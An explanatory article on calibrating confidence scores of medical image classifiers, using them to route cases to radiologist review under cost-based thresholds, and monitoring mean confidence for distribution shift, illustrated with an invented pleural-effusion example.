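# Confidence scores in medical AI: routing predictions to clinician review and monitoring for distribution shift

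## Confidence scores, calibration and distribution shift

A medical classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "disease present" and "disease absent", from an image or a patient record. Most classifiers give a number between 0 and 1 with each prediction, and users commonly read it as confidence, meaning the chance that the prediction is right. This number appeals to hospitals because it arrives with the prediction, whereas a confirmed diagnosis may take weeks or never come. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note that the images a classifier receives after deployment have no established diagnosis, which makes its performance difficult or impossible to assess.

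### From an image to a confidence value

Take a hospital that runs a classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, on 400 chest X-rays a week. (The hospital is imaginary, and so are its figures.) For each image the network first computes a raw score z, which engineers call the logit and which can be any number, negative or positive. A fixed formula, the sigmoid function, then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

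p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result, p, is the positive-class probability, which here is the probability the model gives to "effusion present". One of Monday's images gets z = −2.44, so p = 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts "no effusion". Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts, in this case 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. For two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it never falls below 0.5.

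A radiologist may care more about the probability of effusion, p = 0.08, than about the model's confidence in its negative prediction. If the probabilities are well calibrated, 8 of every 100 patients with such an image have an effusion, and the negative prediction misses all 8. Confidence is the probability that a prediction is correct, whether positive or negative, so sorting by confidence can rank images differently from sorting by p. If two more images have p = 0.97 and p = 0.55, a worklist sorted by highest p runs 0.97, 0.55, 0.08, and the radiologist opens the likely effusion first. A worklist sorted by lowest confidence runs 0.55, 0.08, 0.97 and puts the likely effusion last.

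Many clinical products rank cases by suspicion. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that commercial models in breast screening can use a malignancy risk score to send examinations to one reader or two. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) tested a program in Australia that sorted mammograms into ten groups by cancer risk. The system in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* scored each lesion from 0 to 95 for the likelihood of cancer, and the evaluation applied a cut-off of 1. The simple rule for confidence doesn't work with a cut-off that low. If the effusion classifier flagged everything above p = 0.05, for example, Monday's image would become a positive prediction with a confidence of 0.08. A hospital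 has to find out which number a product reports before building anything on it.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made their main yardstick. The recipe has three steps. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

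ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For one week of the effusion classifier, with radiologists supplying the right answers, the calculation might look like this.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 20 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
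| 0.80–0.90 | 40 | 0.85 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 300 | 0.97 | 282 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.035. Because the model is overconfident in every bin, this equals the gap between its mean confidence over the week (0.91) and its accuracy (0.875). The bottom row has the smallest gap but probably matters most. At a mean confidence of 0.97, we would expect 9 errors among those 300 images, but the model made 18.

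A low ECE is limited evidence of good calibration. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins and is sensitive to small test sets (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*). In the table, one more correct answer in any of the 20-image bins would close that bin's gap. Models trained on unbalanced data also tend to be overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one, and these errors can offset each other in a single pooled figure (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*). A low ECE for confidence therefore does not establish that p = 0.08 means 8 patients in 100.

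A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 80 of 400 patients have an effusion, a program that answers "no effusion, confidence 0.80" to every image is right 80% of the time and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Because every image gets the same score, the score doesn't help a hospital decide which images to look at again.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were much more confident than accurate, and they attributed this to how the networks were trained. Training lowers a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability is 0.90 and 0.010 if it is 0.99. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing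 the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1. The network is then overconfident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. Miscalibration grew with the depth and width of the network and with weaker regularisation (techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number T before the sigmoid:

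p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on a set of labelled images held back from training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. For Monday's image, T = 2 raises p from 0.08 to 0.23 and lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.77, while T = 0.75 raises the confidence to 0.96. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, adjusting only T cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

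With a cut-off of 0.5, temperature scaling doesn't change any predictions, so accuracy stays the same. In a two-class model, it also doesn't change how images rank by confidence. A hospital that fully reviews the least confident tenth of its X-rays would therefore pick the same ones before and after scaling. If it instead reviewed every X-ray scoring below 0.80, the selection would change because scaling can move scores across that threshold.

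Overconfidence is common but not universal. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that still newer models tended to be underconfident on familiar images, and that lessons from web photographs carried over poorly to four biomedical datasets. Fitted temperatures (T) for medical models can be above or below 1. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a T of 2.5. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports values between about 0.25 and 0.4 for cervical cell images, and 0.25 was the lowest value the search allowed. Developers therefore have to measure whether each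 model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

All of this fitting uses data from one set of patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers built or validated it on. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define the main kinds by what changes and what stays fixed. Below, X is the image, Y is the diagnosis, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the diagnosis given the image.

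Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The standard example is a new scanner, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds changes in acquisition protocols and patient populations. Equipment varies a good deal even within one national service. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in UK breast screening and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels, though it did not measure their effect on AI performance. A model that gave the true probability of effusion for every possible image would stay calibrated under covariate shift, but no real model gives these probabilities, and Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a model's behaviour on kinds of variation missing from its training images. They use a separate term, acquisition shift, for scanner changes, because the patient's anatomy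 is the same and only the image differs.

Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease, while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. Guan and colleagues note that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underpredict risk in a hospital where 20% do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Suppose the effusion classifier had calibrated probabilities at 20% prevalence and moves to a heart-failure ward where prevalence is 40%. The odds of disease before seeing the image rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67, and the correct odds for every image rise by the same factor. For Monday's image, they rise from 0.087 to 0.23, which means a 19% chance of effusion. The model still outputs 8%, so it reports a confidence of 0.92 when the correct value is 0.81.

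Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same image now calls for a different diagnosis. Updated clinical guidelines can cause it. If the radiology department starts to count a trace of fluid as an effusion in April, some images that the model correctly classified as negative in March are now missed effusions. The model gives these images the same p and confidence as before because the pixels are the same.

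In practice, different kinds of shift often occur together. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method for distinguishing between prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, because the right correction depends on the type of shift. A hospital that knows its new prevalence can correct the probabilities with the arithmetic above, but it may need new labels if the definition of disease has changed.

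### Two uses and the assumption they share

Hospitals and developers use confidence scores to route individual cases and to monitor for changes over time. In routing, the effusion classifier's predictions above 0.95 might get a quick look, while those below 0.80 go to a radiologist for a full reading. Each site can choose its own thresholds. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, studies this kind of deferral, in which the model's answer stands when its certainty is high and a doctor decides the other cases. For monitoring, they track mean confidence. If the mean over the 400 weekly images drops to 0.86 from 0.91 during a reference period of accepted performance, the patients, equipment or practice may have changed, and accuracy may have changed too.

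Routing predictions to clinician review and monitoring for distribution shift both assume that a confidence score corresponds to the same accuracy in deployment as it did at validation. If predictions scored around 0.97 were correct 94% of the time at validation, about 94% of them should still be correct in deployment. Otherwise, a review threshold of 0.95 or a weekly average confidence of 0.91 has no fixed meaning.

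Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) report the closest test for the running example in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. For pleural effusion, the ECE on MIMIC-CXR was 0.18 for one network and 0.10 for the other. Temperatures fitted on CheXpert (about 0.75) did not reduce the ECE, and they raised mean confidence on wrong predictions from 0.72 to 0.76 and from 0.70 to 0.74. The failure to reduce ECE is more informative than the rise in confidence, which is partly arithmetic because any T below 1 raises confidence on right and wrong predictions alike. The results call for caution because the study used only 202 images to fit T. It also counted uncertain labels as disease in training but excluded them from the test, so some of the error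 may come from labelling rather than the images.

Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, and that under heavy image corruption, recalibration could be worse than no recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set could improve single models' calibration under shift, but often worsened it on familiar images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where a distribution shift required the team to reset the threshold.

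Researchers and developers respond to the problem in four ways. Some hold that calibrated confidence scores are good enough to set review priorities, so that clinicians spend their time on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Others treat a fall in mean confidence as an early warning that accuracy is falling. A third group doubts that a model can evaluate its own predictions and wants the confidence score to come from outside the model. A fourth argues that no score can replace confirmed diagnoses, and that monitoring needs labelled cases and formal statistical tests.

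## The view that calibrated confidence can set review priorities

Radiologists have limited time, and most of a reasonable classifier's predictions are right. In the example week, 350 of the 400 effusion predictions were correct, so a radiologist who gave every image equal attention would spend seven-eighths of the time confirming correct predictions. Calibrated confidence lets the hospital estimate which predictions are most likely to be among the other 50. A prediction at 0.97 has a 3% chance of being wrong and one at 0.55 has a 45% chance, so reviewing 100 predictions at 0.55 should turn up fifteen times as many errors as reviewing 100 at 0.97. Supporters of confidence bands therefore want hospitals to release high-confidence predictions without review and spend radiologists' time on the rest.

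On this view, the released band can contain errors, as long as the hospital knows roughly how many there are and the time saved prevents more harm elsewhere than those errors cause.

### From character readers to laboratory results

The idea is older than medical AI. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied the automatic reading of printed characters. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could reject those instead of guessing. Chow gave each outcome (an error, a rejection, a correct reading) a weight for its consequences and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total. Highleyman (1962) described the simplest case, in which every error has weight c, every rejection has a smaller weight c₀, and a correct reading has weight zero. The machine should reject a character whenever the chance of error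 is above c₀/c. If a rejection has a fifth of the weight of an error, the machine answers only when its confidence is above 0.80.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio to explain why calibration errors matter most near the threshold. The hospital only has to know which side of the threshold an image falls on. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.80.

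Clinical laboratories have a similar practice called autoverification, in which software releases routine results and holds the rest for a specialist. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes rules covering instrument warnings, calibration, sample quality, critical values and changes from the patient's earlier results. A result that breaks any rule goes to a clinical biochemist with a note of which rule it broke. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compared four versions of such a system on 47,887 results for HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose. Between 78.8% and 83.7% passed without manual review.

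Laboratories that use autoverification release some medical results without a specialist looking at them. This practice is weaker evidence about confidence scores, because the rules don't use a probability that the result is right. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, for example, the laboratory took percentiles from six years of patient results and then agreed on limits with endocrinologists. A percentile measures how unusual a result is. The laboratory also held back results when quality control failed or when a value had changed too much from the patient's last one, and an image classifier's confidence includes neither check.

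### Thresholds from costs

A missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so each needs its own value. Let R be the loss from one review, M the loss from a missed disease and F the loss from a false alarm, all in the same unit. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

If the hospital releases a negative prediction, it misses the disease with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. A review costs R. Release is cheaper when

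pM < R, or p < R/M

If the hospital releases a positive prediction, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Release is cheaper when

(1 − p)F < R, or p > 1 − R/F

Between these two limits, review has the lowest expected loss. With R = 1, M = 100 and F = 10, the hospital releases negatives below p = 0.01 and positives above p = 0.90. Monday's image, at p = 0.08, has an expected loss of 8 if the hospital releases it as negative and 1 if a radiologist reads it, so it goes to the radiologist even though the model's confidence is 0.92.

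A rule such as "above 90% confidence needs no review" would have released it. In this example, that rule sets the right limit for positives, but for negatives it allows p to reach 0.10, ten times the correct limit. Among 100 images at p = 0.05, the hospital would miss 5 effusions, at a cost of 500, to save 100 in reviews. Raising the threshold to 99% corrects the limit for negatives but sends too many positives to review. At p = 0.95, a release costs 0.5 on average and a review costs 1, yet a radiologist would review every such image. A single confidence threshold sets the right limits for both positives and negatives only if M and F are equal.

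The same costs also determine the cut-off between positive and negative when nobody is available to review. Calling an image negative has an expected cost of pM, and calling it positive has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. These are equal at p = F/(F + M), which is 0.09 here. Pauker and Kassirer developed this threshold model for treatment decisions, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *The threshold model revisited* also considers values that depend on the probability. This could easily happen with effusions. If images with a low p tend to show small effusions, which do less harm when missed, M is lower for those images and the limit for releasing negatives should be higher.

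The limits are sensitive to the costs, which are judgements. If M is 50 instead of 100, the lower limit doubles to 0.02. The limits also depend on p being right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has the exact probabilities that Chow's rule requires. The paper describes an alternative based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased patients flagged by a model against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible cut-off. The developer uses labelled cases to find the two cut-offs with the lowest total cost. In theory this gives the same answer as the cost rule, and it works with any score that ranks patients well, even if the score is uncalibrated.

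Both methods work poorly at a limit as low as 0.01 because there are few effusions to count. Among 1,000 X-rays that each have a true effusion probability of 0.01, a hospital would expect 10 effusions, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Radiologists make mistakes too. Suppose the reader finds a share Se of the effusions (the sensitivity) and correctly clears a share Sp of the images without one (the specificity), and that the reader's answer replaces the model's. A review now costs

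R + p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)F

Setting this equal to the cost of each kind of release gives the new limits:

- release as negative below p = [R + (1 − Sp)F] / [Se × M + (1 − Sp)F]
- release as positive above p = [Sp × F − R] / [Sp × F + (1 − Se)M]

With the same costs as before, the limits move like this.

| Reader's sensitivity | Reader's specificity | Release as negative below | Release as positive above |
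|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.28 |

The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit falls sharply because a reader who misses one effusion in ten will overturn some correct positive predictions, and each of those errors carries a penalty of 100. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the equivalent limits for an imperfect diagnostic test, which also come from Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor rules the disease out without a test below the testing threshold and treats without one above the test-treatment threshold. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the practical rule that a further test is useful only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold.

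An X-ray with p = 0.60 does not meet that condition. If the reader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 calls it negative, the probability of effusion falls to 0.14 by Bayes' rule. That is still above the 0.09 threshold, so the hospital should treat the image as positive whatever the reader says.

Few hospitals would act on an upper limit of 0.44, and with good reason, because the formula assumes that the reader overrules the model without weighing its score and is equally accurate at every value of p. But Konuk and colleagues found that doctors also made more errors on the cases where the study's model was less certain. Still, the calculation shows that sending more cases to review can make the results worse.

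It also matters whether the reader and the model make the same mistakes. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that clears patients below a fixed score and leaves the others to a radiologist. Suppose that, of 100 cancers, the radiologist would miss 10 and the program clears 5. The combined system misses 10 cancers if those 5 are all among the radiologist's 10, and 15 if none of them are. Ruling patients out therefore works better when the program and the radiologist agree on the diseased cases. It also works better when they disagree on the healthy ones, because the program then clears women whom the radiologist would have recalled unnecessarily.

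Mastrianni and colleagues showed that both effects reverse when patients are ruled in, meaning that a high score counts as positive without a reading. Three mammography datasets were consistent with the theory. To work out the effect of a release band, a hospital therefore needs the model's and the radiologist's answers on the same patients, not just the accuracy of each.

### Several levels of review

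Hospitals usually offer more than one kind of review, and the same method can choose among them. Each option has an expected loss that is linear in p, and for each image the hospital chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. The figures below are invented, with M = 100 and F = 10 as before, and they assume that reviewers sometimes miss effusions but never raise false alarms.

| Option | Cost of review | Effusions missed | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
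|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as negative | 0 | all | 100p | below 0.003 |
| Quick check | 0.2 | 30% | 0.2 + 30p | 0.003 to 0.032 |
| Full reading | 1 | 5% | 1 + 5p | 0.032 to 0.25 |
| Two readers | 2 | 1% | 2 + p | 0.25 to 0.73 |
| Release as positive | 0 | none | 10(1 − p) | above 0.73 |

Monday's image gets a full reading. The release band for negatives is narrower than under the two-limit rule (0.003 instead of 0.01), because the quick check is worth doing on some images that wouldn't justify a full reading. An option should have a band only if it has the lowest expected cost for some range of scores. If the quick check had a cost of 0.8, it would never meet that condition, and the hospital should drop it. The number of bands therefore depends on the kinds of review a department can offer, and it need not be three.

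### Queue capacity and the error-coverage curve

Many departments can't quantify the harm of a missed effusion, but they know how many images their staff can read. For such cases, Chow proposed an alternative criterion in 1957, which fixes the share of predictions rejected and minimises the errors among the rest. If the radiologists can fully read 60 images a week, they take the 60 with the lowest confidence. In the example week, those are the images below 0.80, and they contain 24 of the 50 errors.

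When one kind of error is worse than the other, the hospital should order the queue by expected loss instead of confidence. Suppose p is the probability that an image is positive, M = 100 is the loss from a missed case and F = 10 is the loss from a false alarm. Releasing the image as negative has an expected loss of pM, and releasing it as positive has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. The image's score is the smaller of the two. An image at p = 0.08 scores 8, one at p = 0.55 scores 4.5 and one at p = 0.97 scores 0.3, so the radiologist reads them in that order.

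Limited reading time has the same effect as a higher review cost. If radiologists only have time to read the images that score above 4, the hospital is behaving as if R were 4, with limits of 0.04 and 0.60. Managers can compare that 4 with the actual cost of a review to see whether more reading time would be worth the expense.

A fixed review quota and a fixed confidence threshold also behave differently when the patient population changes. A department that always reads the least confident 15% of cases keeps the same workload, but the risk in the cases it releases can rise unnoticed. With a fixed threshold, the risk at the threshold stays the same as long as the scores remain calibrated, but the queue may grow beyond what the staff can handle.

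Analysts usually compare policies by plotting error against coverage, which is the share of cases that the model settles without full review. They sort labelled cases from highest to lowest confidence and work down the list, recording the error rate among the cases released so far. The example week gives these points.

| Coverage | Released | Errors among released | Error rate among released | Overall error, perfect reviewer | Overall error, reviewer wrong 10% of the time |
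|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 380 | 40 | 10.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 360 | 32 | 8.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| 85% | 340 | 26 | 7.6% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| 75% | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0% | 10.0% |

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. If a model's confidence scores were true probabilities, a hospital could therefore plot the whole trade-off between errors and rejections without labelled cases. Because the example model is overconfident, its curve would understate its error rate.

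*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates another of Chow's results, that the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there. Reviewing ten more images removes an average of four errors at a confidence of 0.60 but only half an error at 0.95, so the first reviews remove the most errors.

Konuk and colleagues count every error, whether the model or the reader made it, as in the last column. They object that the error rate among released cases ignores what happens to the cases the model hands over. That rate falls all the way down the table, so using it alone would seem to favor reviewing everything. A reader who is wrong 10% of the time makes fewer errors than the model in the lower bins, where the model is wrong at least 20% of the time, but more in the top bin, where the model is wrong 6% of the time. Of the policies in the table, 75% coverage gives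 the fewest total errors with that reader. Konuk and colleagues found a similar optimum with real doctors reading ovarian ultrasound, and they warn that a threshold chosen on validation data may not suit a new hospital or device.

### Where published cut-offs come from

Published schemes seldom include this arithmetic. *Confidence Thresholding*, a guidance page from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, suggests that predictions with confidence above 95% proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% get extra validation or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight. It offers these thresholds as examples and doesn't derive them. Its other examples use 98% and 85% for self-driving cars and 90% and 70% for fraud detection. The page also warns that many models are poorly calibrated, that confident predictions can be wrong, and that fixed thresholds can become unsuitable over time.

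A confidence threshold for releasing predictions without review implies how many reviews preventing one error is worth. Under the simple rule with a perfect reviewer, releasing predictions above 95% makes sense if preventing any error, whether a missed disease or a false alarm, is worth 20 reviews. A 90% threshold implies 10 reviews. A hospital that thinks preventing a missed cancer is worth 100 reviews would need a 99% threshold for its negative predictions.

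Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, propose confidence bands for a diabetes model that combines four classifiers. Predictions above 0.9 suit automatic decision support "with no added review", those from 0.7 to 0.9 could use some basic validation, and those at 0.7 or below need further examination, tests or a specialist. They justify the bands with a calibration analysis, which found an ECE of 0.032 on a dataset from Frankfurt and 0.087 on a smaller dataset of Pima patients. A low ECE is a reason to trust the scores in general, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.9 over 0.95, and the argument for the bands doesn't account for the harm from errors or the work of review. Syed and colleagues describe missed diagnoses as potentially very serious, yet they apply the same 0.9 threshold to predictions of "diabetic" and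 "not diabetic".

The score is also hard to interpret. For each patient, the program measures how far the four classifiers' outputs are from a unanimous "diabetic" and from a unanimous "not diabetic", and converts each distance Λ into a membership score, e^(−βΛ). The larger score determines the band. The two scores don't have to add up to 1, and are 0.34 and 0.99 for the first patient in the worked example. The constant β also affects who gets reviewed. The worked example appears to use a β of about 1.9, whereas Syed and colleagues report 2.5 as the best value for the Frankfurt data. At 2.5, the second patient's score would drop from 0.92 to just under 0.90, and that patient would lose the "no added review" label even though their medical data hadn't changed.

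### Gray zones with rule-in and rule-out limits

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, offer a more explicit way to set the bands. Clinicians first set targets for the lowest acceptable positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that are right, and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative calls that are right. Software then searches every score in a set of local labelled cases for two cut-offs. The rule-in zone starts at the lowest score above which the cases meet the PPV target, and the rule-out zone ends at the highest score below which the cases meet the NPV target. A clinician has to review every case in the "gray zone" between them.

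The method has two other modes. A hospital can cap the share of cases in the gray zone and fix one target, and the software finds the best achievable value for the other. Or it can assign a value to each outcome (true and false positives, true and false negatives, and review), and the software finds the pair of limits with the highest total value. This is the R/M calculation above, done by counting. In one example, where the policy treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best solution released no negatives, which is what R/M gives as M becomes very large.

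Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two commercial mammography programs with 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them showing cancer. The first program had the higher area under the ROC curve (AUC), 0.928 against 0.882. AUC measures how well a score ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. But when the rule-out zone had to be free of cancers, the second program cleared more women, 290 against 167. A hospital that wants to release negatives should therefore compare programs at the low end of the score range, because the program with the higher overall AUC may be the wrong choice.

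The limit behind those figures depends on very little data. With a target of 100%, the lowest-scoring cancer in the set determines it, so one unusual or mislabelled case could move it a long way. Even if nothing changes, a new cancer has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below the lowest of 400. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds near 100% depend on sparse data and may be unstable.

The targets also apply to the average of a zone, while the cost rule applies at its edge. Say a rule-out zone contains 200 images with p = 0.002 and 50 with p = 0.04. On average, 2.4 of the 250 patients have the disease, so the zone meets an NPV target of 99%. But each of the 50 images at the edge has a 4% chance of disease, four times the 1% limit set by the costs in the running example. Because the many low-risk images bring the average down, a hospital using an average target should check the error rate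 near the boundary separately.

Prevalence is the larger problem, because PPV and NPV both depend on it. Cancer was present in 40% of the test mammograms, far more than in any screening programme. By Bayes' rule, a rule-in zone with a PPV of 95% at that prevalence would have a PPV of about 22% if 1% of women had cancer and nothing else changed. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% and called for validation on larger datasets from several centres. Before using such limits, a hospital would have to recalculate them for its own prevalence. It would also need local labelled cases if its images differ from those in the original set.

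## The view that mean confidence can warn of falling accuracy

Even a hospital that has set its review bands carefully has to find out when they stop working. It can check directly by comparing predictions with established diagnoses, but a CT scan may not confirm an effusion until days after the chest X-ray, and most patients the model clears never have another test. Confidence scores are available for all 400 images on the day the hospital takes them, so supporters of confidence monitoring track the weekly average score and investigate when it falls.

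They also argue against monitoring the images themselves. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a shift in the data doesn't always change a model's performance, and that teams that assume it does may retrain models unnecessarily. Suppose a software update prints a larger logo in the corner of every X-ray. A monitor of pixel values would raise an alarm, but if the logo doesn't affect the classifier's output, mean confidence stays at 0.91 and nobody has to investigate.

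### Why mean confidence can stand in for accuracy

Let S be the confidence of a prediction, and let C be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If calibration is perfect, the proof takes two lines:

E[C | S = s] = s, for every s

E[C] = E[ E[C | S] ] = E[S]

The first line defines calibration, and the second averages it over all cases. The expected accuracy, E[C], therefore equals the expected mean confidence, E[S]. For example, 100 predictions at 0.97 and 100 at 0.55 should include 97 + 55 = 152 correct ones. That is an accuracy of 0.76, which is also the mean confidence.

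The proof requires the model to be calibrated on this week's patients. Calibration in the reference period is not enough, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make the model miscalibrated. Mean confidence can still match accuracy when the model is miscalibrated, if overconfidence in some predictions offsets underconfidence in others.

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that, under perfect calibration, mean confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy. Unbiased means that its errors average out to zero over many samples, and consistent means that it gets closer to the true accuracy as the number of cases grows. They also derive an interval for the accuracy of a single batch by treating each prediction as an independent trial that is correct with probability equal to its confidence, s. The number of correct predictions then follows a Poisson binomial distribution,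 a version of the binomial in which each trial can have a different probability. The variance of that number is the sum of s(1 − s) over the batch.

For the week in the first table, the expected number of correct predictions is 364, with a standard deviation of about 5.2, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 354 to 374. The actual number was 350. It fell below the interval because the model is overconfident, and no one could have detected this from the confidence scores alone.

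### Tests with simulated patients

Kivimäki and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated scores that were calibrated by construction. They drew confidence values and made each prediction correct with a probability equal to its confidence. As they mixed in more low-confidence cases, accuracy fell from 89.7% towards 83.8%, and mean confidence followed it on average in batches of 100 and 500. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it can't show whether real models stay calibrated.

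In a second, more demanding test, they trained seven standard classifiers (none of them neural networks) on 100,000 artificial cases, of which 20% were hard to classify. They then raised the share of hard cases to 60% in steps and estimated accuracy in batches of 500. In the simpler of two set-ups, mean confidence after recalibration differed from actual accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points. That is close to the best possible result, because the accuracy of 500 predictions that are each 90% likely to be correct varies by about 1.1 points through chance alone.

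In the other set-up, two of the seven models failed badly. One of them was logistic regression, whose accuracy dropped from 80.1% to 51.8% while the estimate was off by 26.8 points. Its accuracy at each step matched the share of negative cases in the data, so it was evidently predicting "negative" almost every time. Its confidence stayed near 0.80, which was right when 80% of cases were negative but too high when that share fell to 52%. A hospital could have the same problem with a weak classifier whose confidence mostly reflects how common the disease used to be.

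Across all models and levels of shift, the error in estimated accuracy correlated almost perfectly with calibration error (0.98 and 0.99). Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy from mean confidence reduces to keeping the model calibrated. They advise using this method only where nobody expects concept shift, and monitoring the inputs as well, because confidence may mean little for images unlike any in training. All their data were synthetic, and two of the four authors work at NannyML, whose monitoring software uses the same estimator.

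### A control chart for the weekly mean

Mean confidence varies from week to week even when nothing has changed, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding which falls to investigate. Factories have long had the same problem. Walter Shewhart pioneered the statistical monitoring of production at Bell Labs in the 1920s. The main tool for this is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time between two limits, often set three standard errors from the reference mean.

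During the reference period, the effusion classifier's confidence had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.12 across images. The mean of n images has a standard error of 0.12/√n, so the lower limit is

0.91 − 3 × 0.12/√n

With 400 images a week, the standard error is 0.006 and the limit is 0.892. If a new scanner lowers the true mean to 0.88, the limit is two standard errors above the new mean, so the chart flags about 98% of weeks. A small clinic's chart would flag the same drop much less often, because fewer images make the standard error larger.

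| Images a week | Standard error | Lower limit | Weeks in which the chart flags a fall to 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.024 | 0.838 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.874 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.008 | 0.885 | 70% |
| 400 | 0.006 | 0.892 | 98% |

With 25 images a week, the clinic would wait an average of 25 weeks for an alarm. It could instead pool 16 weeks into one point on the chart, which gives the same limit as 400 images but means waiting up to four months for each point.

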